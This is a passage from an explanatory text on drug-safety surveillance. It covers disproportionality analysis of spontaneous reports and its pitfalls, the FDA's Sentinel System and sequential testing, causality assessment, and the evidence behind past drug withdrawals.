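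According to CIOMS, the methods mostly agree once a drug-event pair has five or more reports. With fewer reports, shrinkage removes many false alarms but may also delay a true one.

### Why the ratios are not risks

The PRR can change while the risk stays the same, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that drug X quadruples anyone's risk of hepatitis. Suppose a newspaper story about nausea prompts 1,000 extra nausea reports on drug X. Hepatitis now makes up 1% of the drug's reports instead of 2%, and the PRR falls from 3.98 to 1.99, just under the usual threshold, although the risk to the liver has not changed. A drug with few other side effects gets few other reports, so the one harm it does cause makes up a larger share of its reports and has a higher PRR. The ratios are therefore unsuitable for deciding which of two drugs is safer.

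The method also assumes that doctors under-report an event to the same extent whatever drug the patient took, and that the rest of the database shows what is normal. CIOMS calls these assumptions weak because there are so many counter-examples. The ratios carry some information about the size of the risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites a study in which the ratios correlated with relative risks from epidemiological studies, although *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes the correlation as weak. A very high ratio is a reason to investigate sooner, but it gives little indication of how many people the drug has harmed.

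### Masking

The ratios compare a drug with the rest of the database, so many reports of the same reaction to another drug can hide a signal. Suppose lawsuits over another medicine add 5,000 hepatitis reports to the table above. Cell c rises from 1,000 to 6,000, and hepatitis now makes up 2.9% of the reports on other drugs. Drug X's PRR falls to 0.68, which could wrongly suggest that the drug protects the liver.

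This happened to the antidepressant venlafaxine, according to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025), which calculated ICs from 39.9 million reports in VigiBase. Rhabdomyolysis is a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. Cholesterol-lowering statins are a well-known cause and are involved in 43% of the database's rhabdomyolysis reports. In 2003 VigiBase had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine against 23 expected, so a reviewer would have seen no excess. Without the statin reports, there were 14 against 6 expected, which passes the threshold. In the full database, the excess became visible only seven years later, in 2010.

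An analyst can remove the reports on the drug that is hiding the others, but must first suspect which drug it is. Removing reports also changes the background against which the other drugs and events are compared. Adding many reports that concern neither the drug nor the event causes the opposite distortion. It lowers the expected number, so a harmless drug may appear to have an excess of reports.

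### Confounding by the illness and by other medicines

The illness that a drug treats can create a false excess of reports, which is a form of confounding. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) with insulin, against 114 expected. But insulin treats diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 reports of stroke with insulin, fewer than the 166 expected.

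Other medicines that patients take can also produce a misleading excess of reports. The blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide had 512 reports of cough against 455 expected. Patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, other blood-pressure drugs that are known to cause coughing. Without the reports involving ACE inhibitors, 322 reports remained against 331 expected.

Confounding can also hide an excess. Finasteride, which men take for an enlarged prostate or hair loss, had 59 reports of breast cancer across both sexes against 47 expected, a difference compatible with chance. But breast cancer is far rarer in men, and among men alone there were 47 reports against about 1 expected. The product information now lists breast cancer in men, but patient-registry studies have given conflicting results, so it remains uncertain whether the drug causes it.

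The usual remedy is to analyse subgroups, such as age groups or countries. The European Medicines Agency says that, at least in large international databases, analysing each subgroup separately works better than combining them into a single adjusted figure. In VigiBase, for example, the antibiotic ceftriaxone had slightly fewer hepatitis reports than expected overall, but there were 31 reports in people over 85 when 13 were expected.

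A badly chosen subgroup of reports can introduce a new error by hiding a real harm. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and it had 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared only serious reports, it had 261 against 291 expected. Heart failure is nearly always serious, so it makes up a much larger share of other drugs' serious reports than of all their reports. Because cancer patients are frail, many of pembrolizumab's other reports also count as serious, so the restriction raised heart failure's share of its reports much less.

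### Publicity, lawsuits and coding

Before 1999, VigiBase had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999 there were 42, against 0.4 expected, after a fraudulent and since retracted paper claimed that the vaccine caused autism. Shrinkage and confidence intervals would not filter out this signal, because they only allow for chance and 42 reports are too many to be due to chance.

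Lawsuits can produce even larger clusters. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and "injury". Only six other reports in VigiBase had that combination. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from a single court case. Without them, docetaxel had 67 reports of anhedonia against 97 expected. The formulas treat each report as an independent observation, which these were not.

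Sometimes the highest scores come from clerical errors. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder that causes swelling. It had 1,707 reports of the disorder, against 0.6 expected. A drug cannot cause a disease that patients inherited, so reporters or coders probably entered the reason for treatment as a reaction, although some reports may describe a real worsening of the disorder.

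The choice of medical term also affects whether a signal appears. Efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, showed no clear excess of peripheral neuropathies (nerve disorders outside the brain and spinal cord) overall, with 23 reports against 16 expected. But there were 10 reports of one kind, demyelinating polyneuropathy, against 2 expected. A broad category can hide a specific harm in this way. Narrow terms can also hide a more general harm, because they divide the reports into groups too small to notice.

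A drug can also deserve investigation when it has no more reports of a reaction than expected. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of abnormal sensitivity to sunlight, against 37 expected. Yet in 2009 the Uppsala centre identified a signal from the 16 cases it then had. The cases came from eight countries, and montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of the 16. Four patients recovered after stopping the drug, and in two of them the problem came back when they took it again. In a two-by-two table, each of those two cases counts the same as a report containing only a drug name and a diagnosis.

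### Testing millions of pairs

A database with 15,000 drug names and 16,000 event terms has 240 million possible tables, one for each pair, according to CIOMS. An analyst might test one drug against 1,000 events that it does not cause, each with a reasonable number of reports. The lower limit of the 95% interval will exceed 1 by chance in about 2.5% of these tests, producing about 25 false alarms.

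Requiring at least three reports removes most of the 240 million pairs. Shrinkage also helps, but Fusaroli and colleagues point out that the IC does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. Some newer methods control that rate by simulation. Tan and colleagues describe one in which a program distributes all the reports on a drug among the events at random, in proportion to how common each event is in the database. It repeats this many times and records the most extreme result each time. The analyst then flags a real result only if it is more extreme than nearly all of those. This limits false alarms from chance, but an excess of reports caused by a lawsuit or a confounding illness will easily pass the test.

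### How well the methods find known reactions

Researchers test these methods on drugs whose reactions are already known. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged drug-reaction pairs that are known reactions, and the other flagged pairs count as false alarms. If a group of drugs has 100 known reactions and a method flags 300 pairs, 60 of which are known reactions, its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 20%, so four out of five alarms are false.

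Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) made the largest comparison, in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*. They compiled a list of known reactions to 220 products, then ran 15 sets of rules, based on five measures of disproportionality, on seven databases (four belonging to companies, one national and two international). They applied the rules month by month, as a regulator would.

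No measure was better than the others. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, and with suitable ones each measure could achieve about the same balance of sensitivity and precision. Absolute performance differed between databases, so a figure from one may not hold in another. The researchers concluded that an organisation can choose whichever measure is easiest to use, and should focus on setting the thresholds and testing them on its own data.

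Precision also fell with every method the longer a product had been on the market. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to the growing number and variety of reports, wider use of the drug, and publicity. The European Medicines Agency suggests regulators could use different thresholds for old and new drugs. It also advises them to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, which would exclude real reactions that raise the risk only a little.

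These tests probably overstate how well the methods find new reactions, because doctors are more likely to recognise and report a reaction that is already on the label. They probably also overstate the number of false alarms, because a flagged pair that is missing from the list counts as one even if it is a real reaction that nobody has confirmed yet.

More complicated models have brought mixed results. In simulations that Tan and colleagues review, flexible Bayesian models estimated the size of an excess better than older ones, but were only about as good at deciding which pairs to flag. Dame and colleagues report a clearer gain from a model that treats related events, such as different kinds of liver damage, as evidence for one another. It outperformed the older model behind the EBGM both in simulations and on reports from the Veneto region of Italy. The simulations are the weaker evidence,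 because researchers who design both the model and the artificial data can easily favour their own assumptions.

Statistical screening has had practical successes. The FDA credits the EBGM method alone with finding a signal of fever-related seizures in young children who received the flu vaccine Fluzone in 2010 and 2011. A retrospective analysis of reports on the Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting the heart to an implanted defibrillator, found that screening would have detected in March 2006 that the wire tended to fracture, ten months before staff using traditional methods noticed. Retrospective tests favor screening, though, because the analysts already know which of the many possible alarms was worth following up.

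Free public databases and large language models have made it easy for people outside the agencies to publish disproportionality analyses, and the number of these analyses has grown very quickly. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of signals from such studies had never been verified. An unverified signal may still be real, but a pharmacist who reads about one cannot tell whether to take it seriously.

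### Why a common harm may produce no signal

Suppose a million people take a painkiller for a year, and 5 in every 1,000 would have had a heart attack without it. That is 5,000 heart attacks. If the drug raises the risk by 30%, there will be 6,500, of which the drug causes 1,500.

Suppose doctors, who seldom blame a drug for a heart attack, report one case in 500. The database then receives 13 reports, compared with 10 if the drug were harmless. Suppose also that the drug has 990 reports of other events, and that heart attacks make up 1% of the reports on other drugs, or 1,990 out of 199,000:

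PRR = (13/1,003) ÷ (1,990/199,000) = 1.30

The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 2.23, so there is no signal. The drug caused 1,500 heart attacks, which added three reports to the database.

Suppose the same painkiller also causes 100 cases of acute liver failure. The illness is rare, and doctors know that drugs can cause it, so they report one case in five. If liver failure makes up 1 in 2,000 of the reports on other drugs, these 20 reports give a PRR of about 39. Any of the methods would flag it at once, although the drug has caused 15 times as many heart attacks.

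If the PRR stayed at 1.3, its lower confidence limit would rise above 1 at about 57 heart-attack reports, which would mean about 4,400 reports on the drug in total. But no number of reports would satisfy the rule that the PRR must be at least 2.

Even if the painkiller passed a threshold, reviewers would have good reason to doubt the result, because confounding can easily produce a PRR of 1.3. Insulin had 1.46 times the expected number of stroke reports because its users have diabetes, and people who take painkillers every day are often old and ill. If similar painkillers also cause heart attacks, their reports raise the background and mask part of the excess. To detect such a harm, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and how many of them had heart attacks, including cases in which no doctor suspected the drug.

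## Searching health records: the FDA's Sentinel System

Health insurers have both of these numbers, at least roughly, because they pay for prescriptions and hospital stays. The FDA searches their records through its Sentinel System. It built the system after Congress ordered it in 2007 to set up active surveillance, a search for harm that does not depend on anyone reporting it.

### How a query works

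Sentinel has no central store of patient records. Insurers and other health organisations keep their own data, and the FDA sends its questions to them. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), written by the contractor that coordinates the network, describes the procedure. If the FDA wanted to know whether a painkiller causes heart attacks, it would go like this:

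1. Each organisation puts its data into a common format, so that prescriptions, diagnoses and dates of insurance cover look the same everywhere. It then runs software that checks more than 900 features of the data for errors.
2. Analysts turn the question into a computer program, mostly from standard parts. They decide who counts as a new user of the painkiller, which diagnosis codes count as a heart attack, how long to follow each patient and which other drug to use for comparison.
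3. Each organisation runs the same program on its own data.
4. It sends back summary results, such as the number of users and heart attacks in each group, and the Operations Center combines them into a report for the FDA.

In April 2024 the network had records on 128.7 million currently insured people. Its data went back to 2000 and covered 1.3 billion person-years. It held 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, presumably because people who change insurers get a new one.

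The main advantage of insurance records over spontaneous reports is that they show how many people took the drug. The painkiller in the earlier example raised the risk of a heart attack by 30% but produced no signal in the reports. Among 20,000 people who took it for a year, insurance records would show about 130 heart attacks, when analysts expected 100. The extra 30 would be in the data even if no doctor suspected the drug. Analysts could also calculate the actual risk, 6.5 heart attacks per 1,000 users a year, which doctors need when they weigh a drug's harms against its benefits.

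Knowing how many people took a drug does not remove confounding, so analysts usually compare its users with people starting another drug for the same condition and adjust for other differences between the groups. The choice of comparison drug can determine the result, as it did in the FDA's study of GLP-1 drugs and NAION.

### GLP-1 drugs and self-harm

In 2023 the FDA used Sentinel to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs. The reports could not show whether the drugs were the cause, because depression is common among people with obesity or diabetes.

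*Real World Evidence for Post-Marketing Drug Safety Outcomes*, a conference presentation (Lyons, 2026), describes several analyses of intentional self-harm in the Sentinel data. Some were descriptive, and others tested whether GLP-1 drugs raised the risk. The FDA found no increase compared with people starting SGLT-2 inhibitors. Doctors prescribe SGLT-2 inhibitors mainly for diabetes, so the two groups were fairly similar, but the result is weaker evidence about people who take a GLP-1 drug only to lose weight.

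Insurance records also miss a lot of self-harm, because a case is recorded only if the patient receives medical care and the doctor chooses the right code. The Sentinel Operations Center lists suicidal thoughts and self-harm among the conditions that coded data capture poorly. If the same share of cases is missing from the records in both groups, the relative risk stays about the same, though its confidence interval widens. The FDA's pooled trials did not depend on billing codes, so the agreement between the two analyses is more reassuring than either result alone.

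### Checking the data repeatedly

Analysts may want to check a new drug's data every month instead of waiting years for a single analysis. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one grows with every check. Sequential tests use a stricter limit, which keeps the total chance at 5% over the whole period.

Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain a version that researchers often use for drugs and vaccines. Let m be the number of events that analysts expect among the drug's users if it is harmless, and c the number that actually occur. If the drug multiplies the risk by R, then c follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, with a mean of Rm. The probability of c events is then e^(−Rm)(Rm)^c/c!. Dividing this by the probability of c events for a harmless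 drug, with R = 1, gives

e^((1 − R)m) × R^c

This ratio is largest when R = c/m, the relative risk that fits the data best. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test figure:

c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

Ten events against four expected give 10 × ln 2.5 − 6, or 3.16. In a single look, chance would produce ten or more events less than 1% of the time. But if analysts plan to keep looking until the expected count reaches 10, the limit is 3.47, and if they plan to continue until it reaches 20, the limit is 3.63. Ten events are therefore not a signal under either plan, though eleven, which give 4.13, would be. For the painkiller, 130 heart attacks against 100 expected give 4.11, just above the limit of 3.95 for surveillance of that length.

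A single early event can trigger this test, because one event against 0.01 expected gives a value of 3.62, above the limit of 3.47 used when monitoring up to 10 expected events. Kulldorff and Silva found that the test works better if analysts wait for at least three or four events before declaring a signal. Requiring three events lowers that limit to 3.06, so ten events against four expected, which fell short of the higher limit, now count as a signal. For a drug that doubles the risk, monitored up to 20 expected events, the same rule raises the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and slightly shortens the average wait for a signal.

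Small increases in risk take much longer to detect. Under a plan that runs to 100 expected events, a drug that quadruples the risk triggers the test, on average, by the time analysts expect 1.5 events. A drug that raises the risk by half triggers it at about 30 expected events. If the number of users is steady, detecting the smaller increase takes about 20 times as long.

The limit controls only false alarms that arise by chance. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the test assumes analysts know the background rate without error. Suppose a drug is harmless, but its users are sicker than the analysts assumed and have 1.5 times the expected number of events. Under the plan that runs to 100 expected events, the test would raise a false alarm about 98% of the time.

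Sentinel's standard tools now include sequential testing. The FDA demonstrated it on COVID-19 treatments, and the project produced a general protocol for later studies.

### Would insurance records have exposed rofecoxib sooner?

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers have since searched records from those years to find when the harm became detectable.

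In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues applied the sequential test to old data from nine American health plans, as if the data were just coming in. They tested five known pairs of drug and harm, with rofecoxib among the drugs, and two pairs in which they expected no harm. The test found four of the five known harms, 13 to 39 months after surveillance began, and raised no false alarms on the other two pairs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that the plans had about eight million members, and that Li later got consistent results for rofecoxib and heart attacks with another sequential method on the same network's data. If surveillance had begun when rofecoxib was launched, a delay of 13 to 39 months would have meant an alarm between June 2000 and August 2002, at least two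 years before the withdrawal.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, tried two other methods on British family doctors' records. The first, a case-control study, compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not, and checked which of them had a recent prescription. It showed a significant excess after three years. The second, a case-crossover study, compared patients with themselves, checking whether they were more likely to be on rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. It showed an excess after two years.

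Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as inherited risk. But when a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it later than earlier, whether or not they have a heart attack. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the estimate. It may be why the relative risk was 3.94 after two years but 1.83 over the whole period, compared with 1.18 in the case-control study. A Danish study they cite is better evidence for an early signal, because it corrects for prescribing trends by making the same comparison in people who had no heart attack. It found the link after a year and a half, whereas a conventional comparison of users and non-users in the same registers took three and a half years.

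These studies benefited from hindsight, as did the retrospective tests of report screening. In 1999 the FDA would have had to pick out heart attacks from thousands of possible diagnoses.

### Searching many outcomes at once

The FDA uses a free program called TreeScan to look for harms that nobody has suggested yet. The program arranges diagnoses in a tree, where circulatory diseases might be a large branch, heart disease a smaller branch, and particular kinds of heart attack the twigs. At every level, TreeScan compares the number of cases among a drug's users with the expected number, then finds the strongest excess anywhere in the tree. It can detect both a rise in one specific diagnosis and a small rise spread over several related ones.

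To limit false alarms from chance, TreeScan uses the same kind of simulation as some newer methods for screening reports. It raises an alert only if the strongest excess in the real data is greater than the strongest excess in at least 95% of simulated datasets in which the drug has no effect.

In 2022 the FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs, each with at least 25,000 new users. The searches excluded cancers and outcomes related to pregnancy. For semaglutide, the alerts included nausea, diarrhoea and constipation, which are known side effects. They also included obesity and sleep apnoea, which many patients had before they took the drug. The Sentinel Operations Center does not list NAION among the alerts. At the rates given earlier, 25,000 people with diabetes would have about seven cases in a year, or ten if semaglutide raised the risk by 43%, and no test could distinguish that difference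 from chance.

The FDA now uses TreeScan routinely and had applied it to eight products by December 2025. Two of the analyses reported by the end of 2024 produced alerts that the FDA investigated further, but it closed both cases at the first stage. The program has mostly confirmed what the trials had already shown.

### When the FDA considers Sentinel sufficient

The core of Sentinel is ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis), which consists of the data in the common format and the standard programs for analysing them. By law, the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after a drug's approval only if it determines that spontaneous reports and ARIA are not sufficient to answer the question. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA does the study itself.

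From 2016 to 2021, the FDA found ARIA insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or about 60%, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). A key reason was the lack of detailed clinical data. An insurance claim shows that a patient had a blood test but usually not the result, and seldom shows whether the patient smokes. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the FDA used ARIA to evaluate the other 133 concerns, and that 54 of those evaluations had ended in a regulatory decision by the time of their review.

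The Operations Center gives more detailed reasons for 2022 to 2024. Excluding pregnancy studies, 60 concerns needed clinical data such as laboratory results, 43 involved conditions that diagnosis codes could not identify properly, and 25 needed longer follow-up than the records allowed, often because cancers take years to appear. Some concerns had several of these problems. Only three concerns had too few patients, so adding insurance claims would help little.

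The FDA can also be strict about accuracy. Eight concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a method for finding the infection in insurance claims, and about 90% of the cases the method identified were genuine. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method tested on patients with multiple sclerosis, the people who would be taking the drugs.

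### What the FDA has used it for

Sentinel has mostly helped the FDA to reassure people or refine a warning. The agency worked on 86 Sentinel studies between 2022 and 2024. These studies contributed to four label changes, five reviews of applications for approval, two advisory committee meetings and one product withdrawal. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry representatives, counts 784 analyses since 2016, with 12 label changes and only one withdrawal.

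One of the label changes began with a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, which belongs to a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs called beta-blockers. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers, why, and how often they had low blood sugar. It combined the results with spontaneous reports and poison-centre data, then added a warning to the labels of the whole class.

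Sentinel has also helped the FDA remove restrictions. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and since 2015 a REMS had required doctors to document regular blood tests. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how well doctors followed the testing schedule and how often patients developed this loss. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, and the FDA ended the REMS in June 2025.

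Some Sentinel studies take years, even with more than 100 million people in the network. The FDA approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, in 2016. The Sentinel study of serious infections in those patients took roughly seven more years to finish and led to no change. For seven of 12 drugs for which the FDA had planned Sentinel monitoring at approval, it was still checking whether enough people were taking them, and faster computers cannot shorten the wait for more patients.

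### Transparency and plans for the system

The FDA publishes its results and the code for its main comparisons, so outsiders can repeat an analysis on their own data. Following a safety concern from start to finish is much harder. Critics have complained about incomplete records, inconsistent terms across documents and the lack of a central public database of the concerns. Some entries are also censored. In the Operations Center's list of signals, a 2023 entry on combined hormonal contraceptives has the suspected harm blacked out.

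Drug companies have an interest in these decisions because they may have to pay for a study if the FDA finds ARIA insufficient. At the December 2025 meeting, their representatives asked about the reasons for such findings and access to the data. They had expected the FDA to find ARIA sufficient more often as the system matured.

The meeting was part of negotiations over the fees that companies pay the FDA, which help fund Sentinel. Under a plan called Sentinel 3.0, the agency wants its own staff to run the analyses instead of contractors. It proposed using some of the fees for ten full-time posts.

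The FDA also wants to add more electronic health records and use generative AI, according to *Integrating Human and Artificial Intelligence for Robust Postmarketing Safety Surveillance Systems*. Health records contain test results and doctors' notes that insurance claims lack. In one project, software read 17 million notes on about 109,000 people with asthma and found considerably more patients with psychiatric and neurological problems than the coded data showed. In another, researchers studied whether SGLT-2 inhibitors cause acute pancreatitis, a question the FDA had found ARIA insufficient to answer. Health records let them identify the illness better and adjust for smoking and alcohol misuse, and they concluded that the drugs were unlikely to increase the risk. But the network that links health records to claims includes only about 25 million people, a fifth of the number with current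 cover in the main network, so it is less able to detect rare harms.

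## Judging cause, and who must prove what

If a drug's users have more of some illness than expected, the drug may be the cause, the users may have been at higher risk anyway, or the excess may be chance. To find out which, assessors examine individual case histories and compare groups of people. They are rarely certain, so the law has to specify how much evidence a regulator needs before acting and who must supply it.

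### Cause in one patient

Suppose one of the 20 hepatitis reports on drug X, the invented medicine from the screening example, is about a 58-year-old woman. Five weeks after starting the drug she turns yellow, and a blood test shows liver enzymes at 20 times the normal level. Tests for hepatitis viruses are negative, a scan shows no gallstones, she hardly drinks, and she takes no other medicine. She stops drug X, and eight weeks later her enzymes are back to normal.

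The timing fits, because her illness began a plausible interval after she took the drug. Her recovery after stopping it also suggests the drug was the cause, although many people recover from hepatitis anyway. A recurrence after restarting the drug would be stronger evidence. But doctors seldom restart a drug they suspect of damaging the liver, because the second injury can be worse, so this evidence comes mostly from mild reactions and accidental restarts.

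The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre sort such cases into four main categories: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. They have two more for reports that lack the necessary information. The woman's case is "probable", because the timing and recovery fit and another cause is unlikely. If she had also taken co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic that can injure the liver, a few weeks earlier, her case would be only "possible". To call a case "certain", assessors also want a specific, recognisable disorder and, if necessary, a recurrence when the patient restarts the drug.

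Naranjo and colleagues published a points system in 1981 to make these judgements more consistent. An unknown answer scores 0:

| Question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
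| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The woman's score falls from 6 to 3 if the antibiotic is a rival explanation. Without that rival, her score would rise from 6 to 8 if she took drug X again by mistake and the hepatitis returned. The last point needed for "definite" is easiest to get when earlier reports have established the reaction, so new reactions, which pharmacovigilance is meant to find, score slightly lower.

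These methods work best for harms that go away. A heart attack does not reverse when the patient stops taking a painkiller, and no doctor would restart the drug to see whether it caused another. A typical case in a 65-year-old smoker scores 2 for timing, 1 for objective evidence and −1 for the other possible causes, for a total of 2, or "possible". In the earlier example of a painkiller that caused 1,500 of 6,500 heart attacks, nearly all 6,500 patients would score about the same, so nobody could tell which 1,500 heart attacks the drug had caused.

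### Cause in populations

For harms like these, researchers have to compare groups. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Thalidomide, which had left the market a few years before, does well on most of them:

- **Strength:** McBride's first three mothers had all taken the drug.
- **Consistency:** doctors in Australia and Germany found the same link independently.
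- **Specificity:** in Hamburg, one unusual group of malformations increased and others did not.
- **Timing:** the mothers had taken the drug during the few weeks when it could damage the embryo.
- **Dose:** this was little help, because a single dose at the wrong time could be enough.
- **Plausibility and coherence:** Somers produced similar deformities in rabbits, although nobody knew the mechanism.
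- **Experiment:** the epidemic ended after companies withdrew the drug.
- **Analogy:** Kelsey reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus.

Hill thought that none of the nine items on his list could prove causation and that none was indispensable, though a cause must come before its effect. He did not intend the list as a scoring system. Specificity is a poor guide to the causes of common illnesses, since heart attacks have many causes and a single drug can do several kinds of harm. Plausibility depends partly on when someone proposes the mechanism. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), a report by a committee advising the FDA, gives little weight to mechanisms that researchers think of only after seeing the harm.

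A randomised trial removes most of these doubts. Chance decides who gets the drug, so in a large trial the groups should be alike in everything else, including risk factors nobody has measured. But a method that guards against overstating a drug's benefits can also understate its harms. Researchers usually analyse patients in the groups to which they were assigned, even if they stopped treatment. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 4%, and each group has 1,000 patients. If everyone assigned the drug takes it, there will be about 40 heart attacks against 20, and the difference will be statistically significant. If half of them stop almost immediately, there will be about 30 against 20. The relative risk falls to 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.6, so the difference is no longer significant. Analysing only the patients who kept taking the drug introduces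 a different error, because they may be healthier than those who stopped.

Non-inferiority trials are especially vulnerable to this dilution. They test whether a drug is worse than another by more than a chosen margin, so a badly run trial can make a dangerous drug look acceptable. The Institute of Medicine also objected that choosing the margin hides a judgement about how much extra risk the drug's benefits justify. It wanted regulators to make that judgement openly, using the estimated difference in risk and its uncertainty.

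In observational studies, doctors choose who gets the drug instead of assigning it at random, which allows the confounding described earlier. If doctors know about a risk and keep the drug from vulnerable patients, the drug can also look safer than it is. But doctors cannot steer patients away from a risk that nobody suspects, so observational studies can be more reliable for unexpected harms than for benefits.

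In 2011, Golder and colleagues made 58 comparisons between pooled trials and pooled observational studies of the same drugs and harms, in work that the Institute of Medicine describes. On average, the trials gave odds ratios only 3% higher, with an interval from 7% lower to 15% higher. The two kinds of study agreed on both direction and statistical significance in 64% of the comparisons. The close average is reassuring about observational studies in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular study, because large errors in opposite directions could also produce it.

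Aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, shows how hard it can be to choose between evidence from trials and evidence from observational studies. Pooled trials up to 2005 found that it worked and did not increase deaths, heart attacks or kidney failure. Early in 2006, an observational study found twice the risk of kidney failure, along with more heart attacks and strokes. A study of 67,000 patients' hospital records, commissioned by the manufacturer, also pointed to harm, but the company disclosed the preliminary results only after the FDA's advisers had met that September. The advisers met again and recommended a stronger label and a new trial, not withdrawal.

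A randomised, Canadian-led trial called BART was already under way. Its organisers stopped it in October 2007 because more patients were dying on aprotinin than on two alternatives, with a relative risk of 1.53 (interval 1.06 to 2.22). The manufacturer's observational study produced a similar final estimate of 1.64. The manufacturer suspended sales at the FDA's request. But in 2012 the European Medicines Agency judged BART's results unreliable and recommended lifting the European suspension for a limited group of patients.

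### From a P value to a probability

Suppose a trial finds an unexpected excess of tinnitus (ringing in the ears) among a drug's users, with a P value of 0.03. This means that if the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 3% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 97% chance that the drug causes tinnitus. That probability also depends on how likely the link was before the trial:

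odds after the trial = odds before the trial × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For a standard test, it can be at most e^(z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the result and no effect. A P value of 0.03 corresponds to a z of 2.17, so the Bayes factor can be at most about 10.5. This maximum favours the hypothesis of harm because it assumes the effect size that fits the data best.

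If the chance that the drug caused tinnitus was 1% before the trial, the odds were 1 to 99. The trial result could multiply those odds by at most 10.5, raising the probability to about 10%. If similar drugs were already under suspicion and the starting probability was 25%, the same result could raise it to as much as 78%. To reach 95%, assessors would have had to think harm about 64% likely before the trial.

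Experts who agree about the new data can therefore disagree about the drug. The main objection to this method is that there is no standard way to choose the starting probability. The Institute of Medicine suggested using rough bands, such as 1–5% or 15–50%, and asking experts to explain their choice. Even rough figures would show whether the experts disagreed about the new study or about what they had believed before it.

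### The evidence behind past withdrawals

Regulators and companies have often withdrawn drugs without any such calculation. Onakpoya and colleagues recorded the highest level of evidence available before each of the 462 withdrawals they studied:

| Highest evidence | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomised follow-up studies | 43 | 9% |
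| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from mechanisms | 56 | 12% |

The case-report category also includes case-control studies, so 71% somewhat overstates the role of individual reports. The share was 85% for products launched in the 1950s and 64% for those launched in the 1990s. It fell to 35% for launches between 2000 and 2008, but that is only 9 of 26 products, with an interval of about 19% to 54%.

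Case reports can be good evidence if the harm is rare, distinctive and unrelated to the illness being treated. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin had more than 50 times as many reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, as other statins. Its maker withdrew it at the FDA's request. The antibiotic trovafloxacin caused no serious liver problems in 7,000 trial patients, so by the rule of three the risk was at most about 1 in 2,300. The FDA had more than 100 reports of liver damage within seven months of the drug's approval, and some of the patients needed transplants or died. The agency added warnings and restricted the drug to hospital patients with infections that threatened life or limb.

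### The burden of proof in the United States

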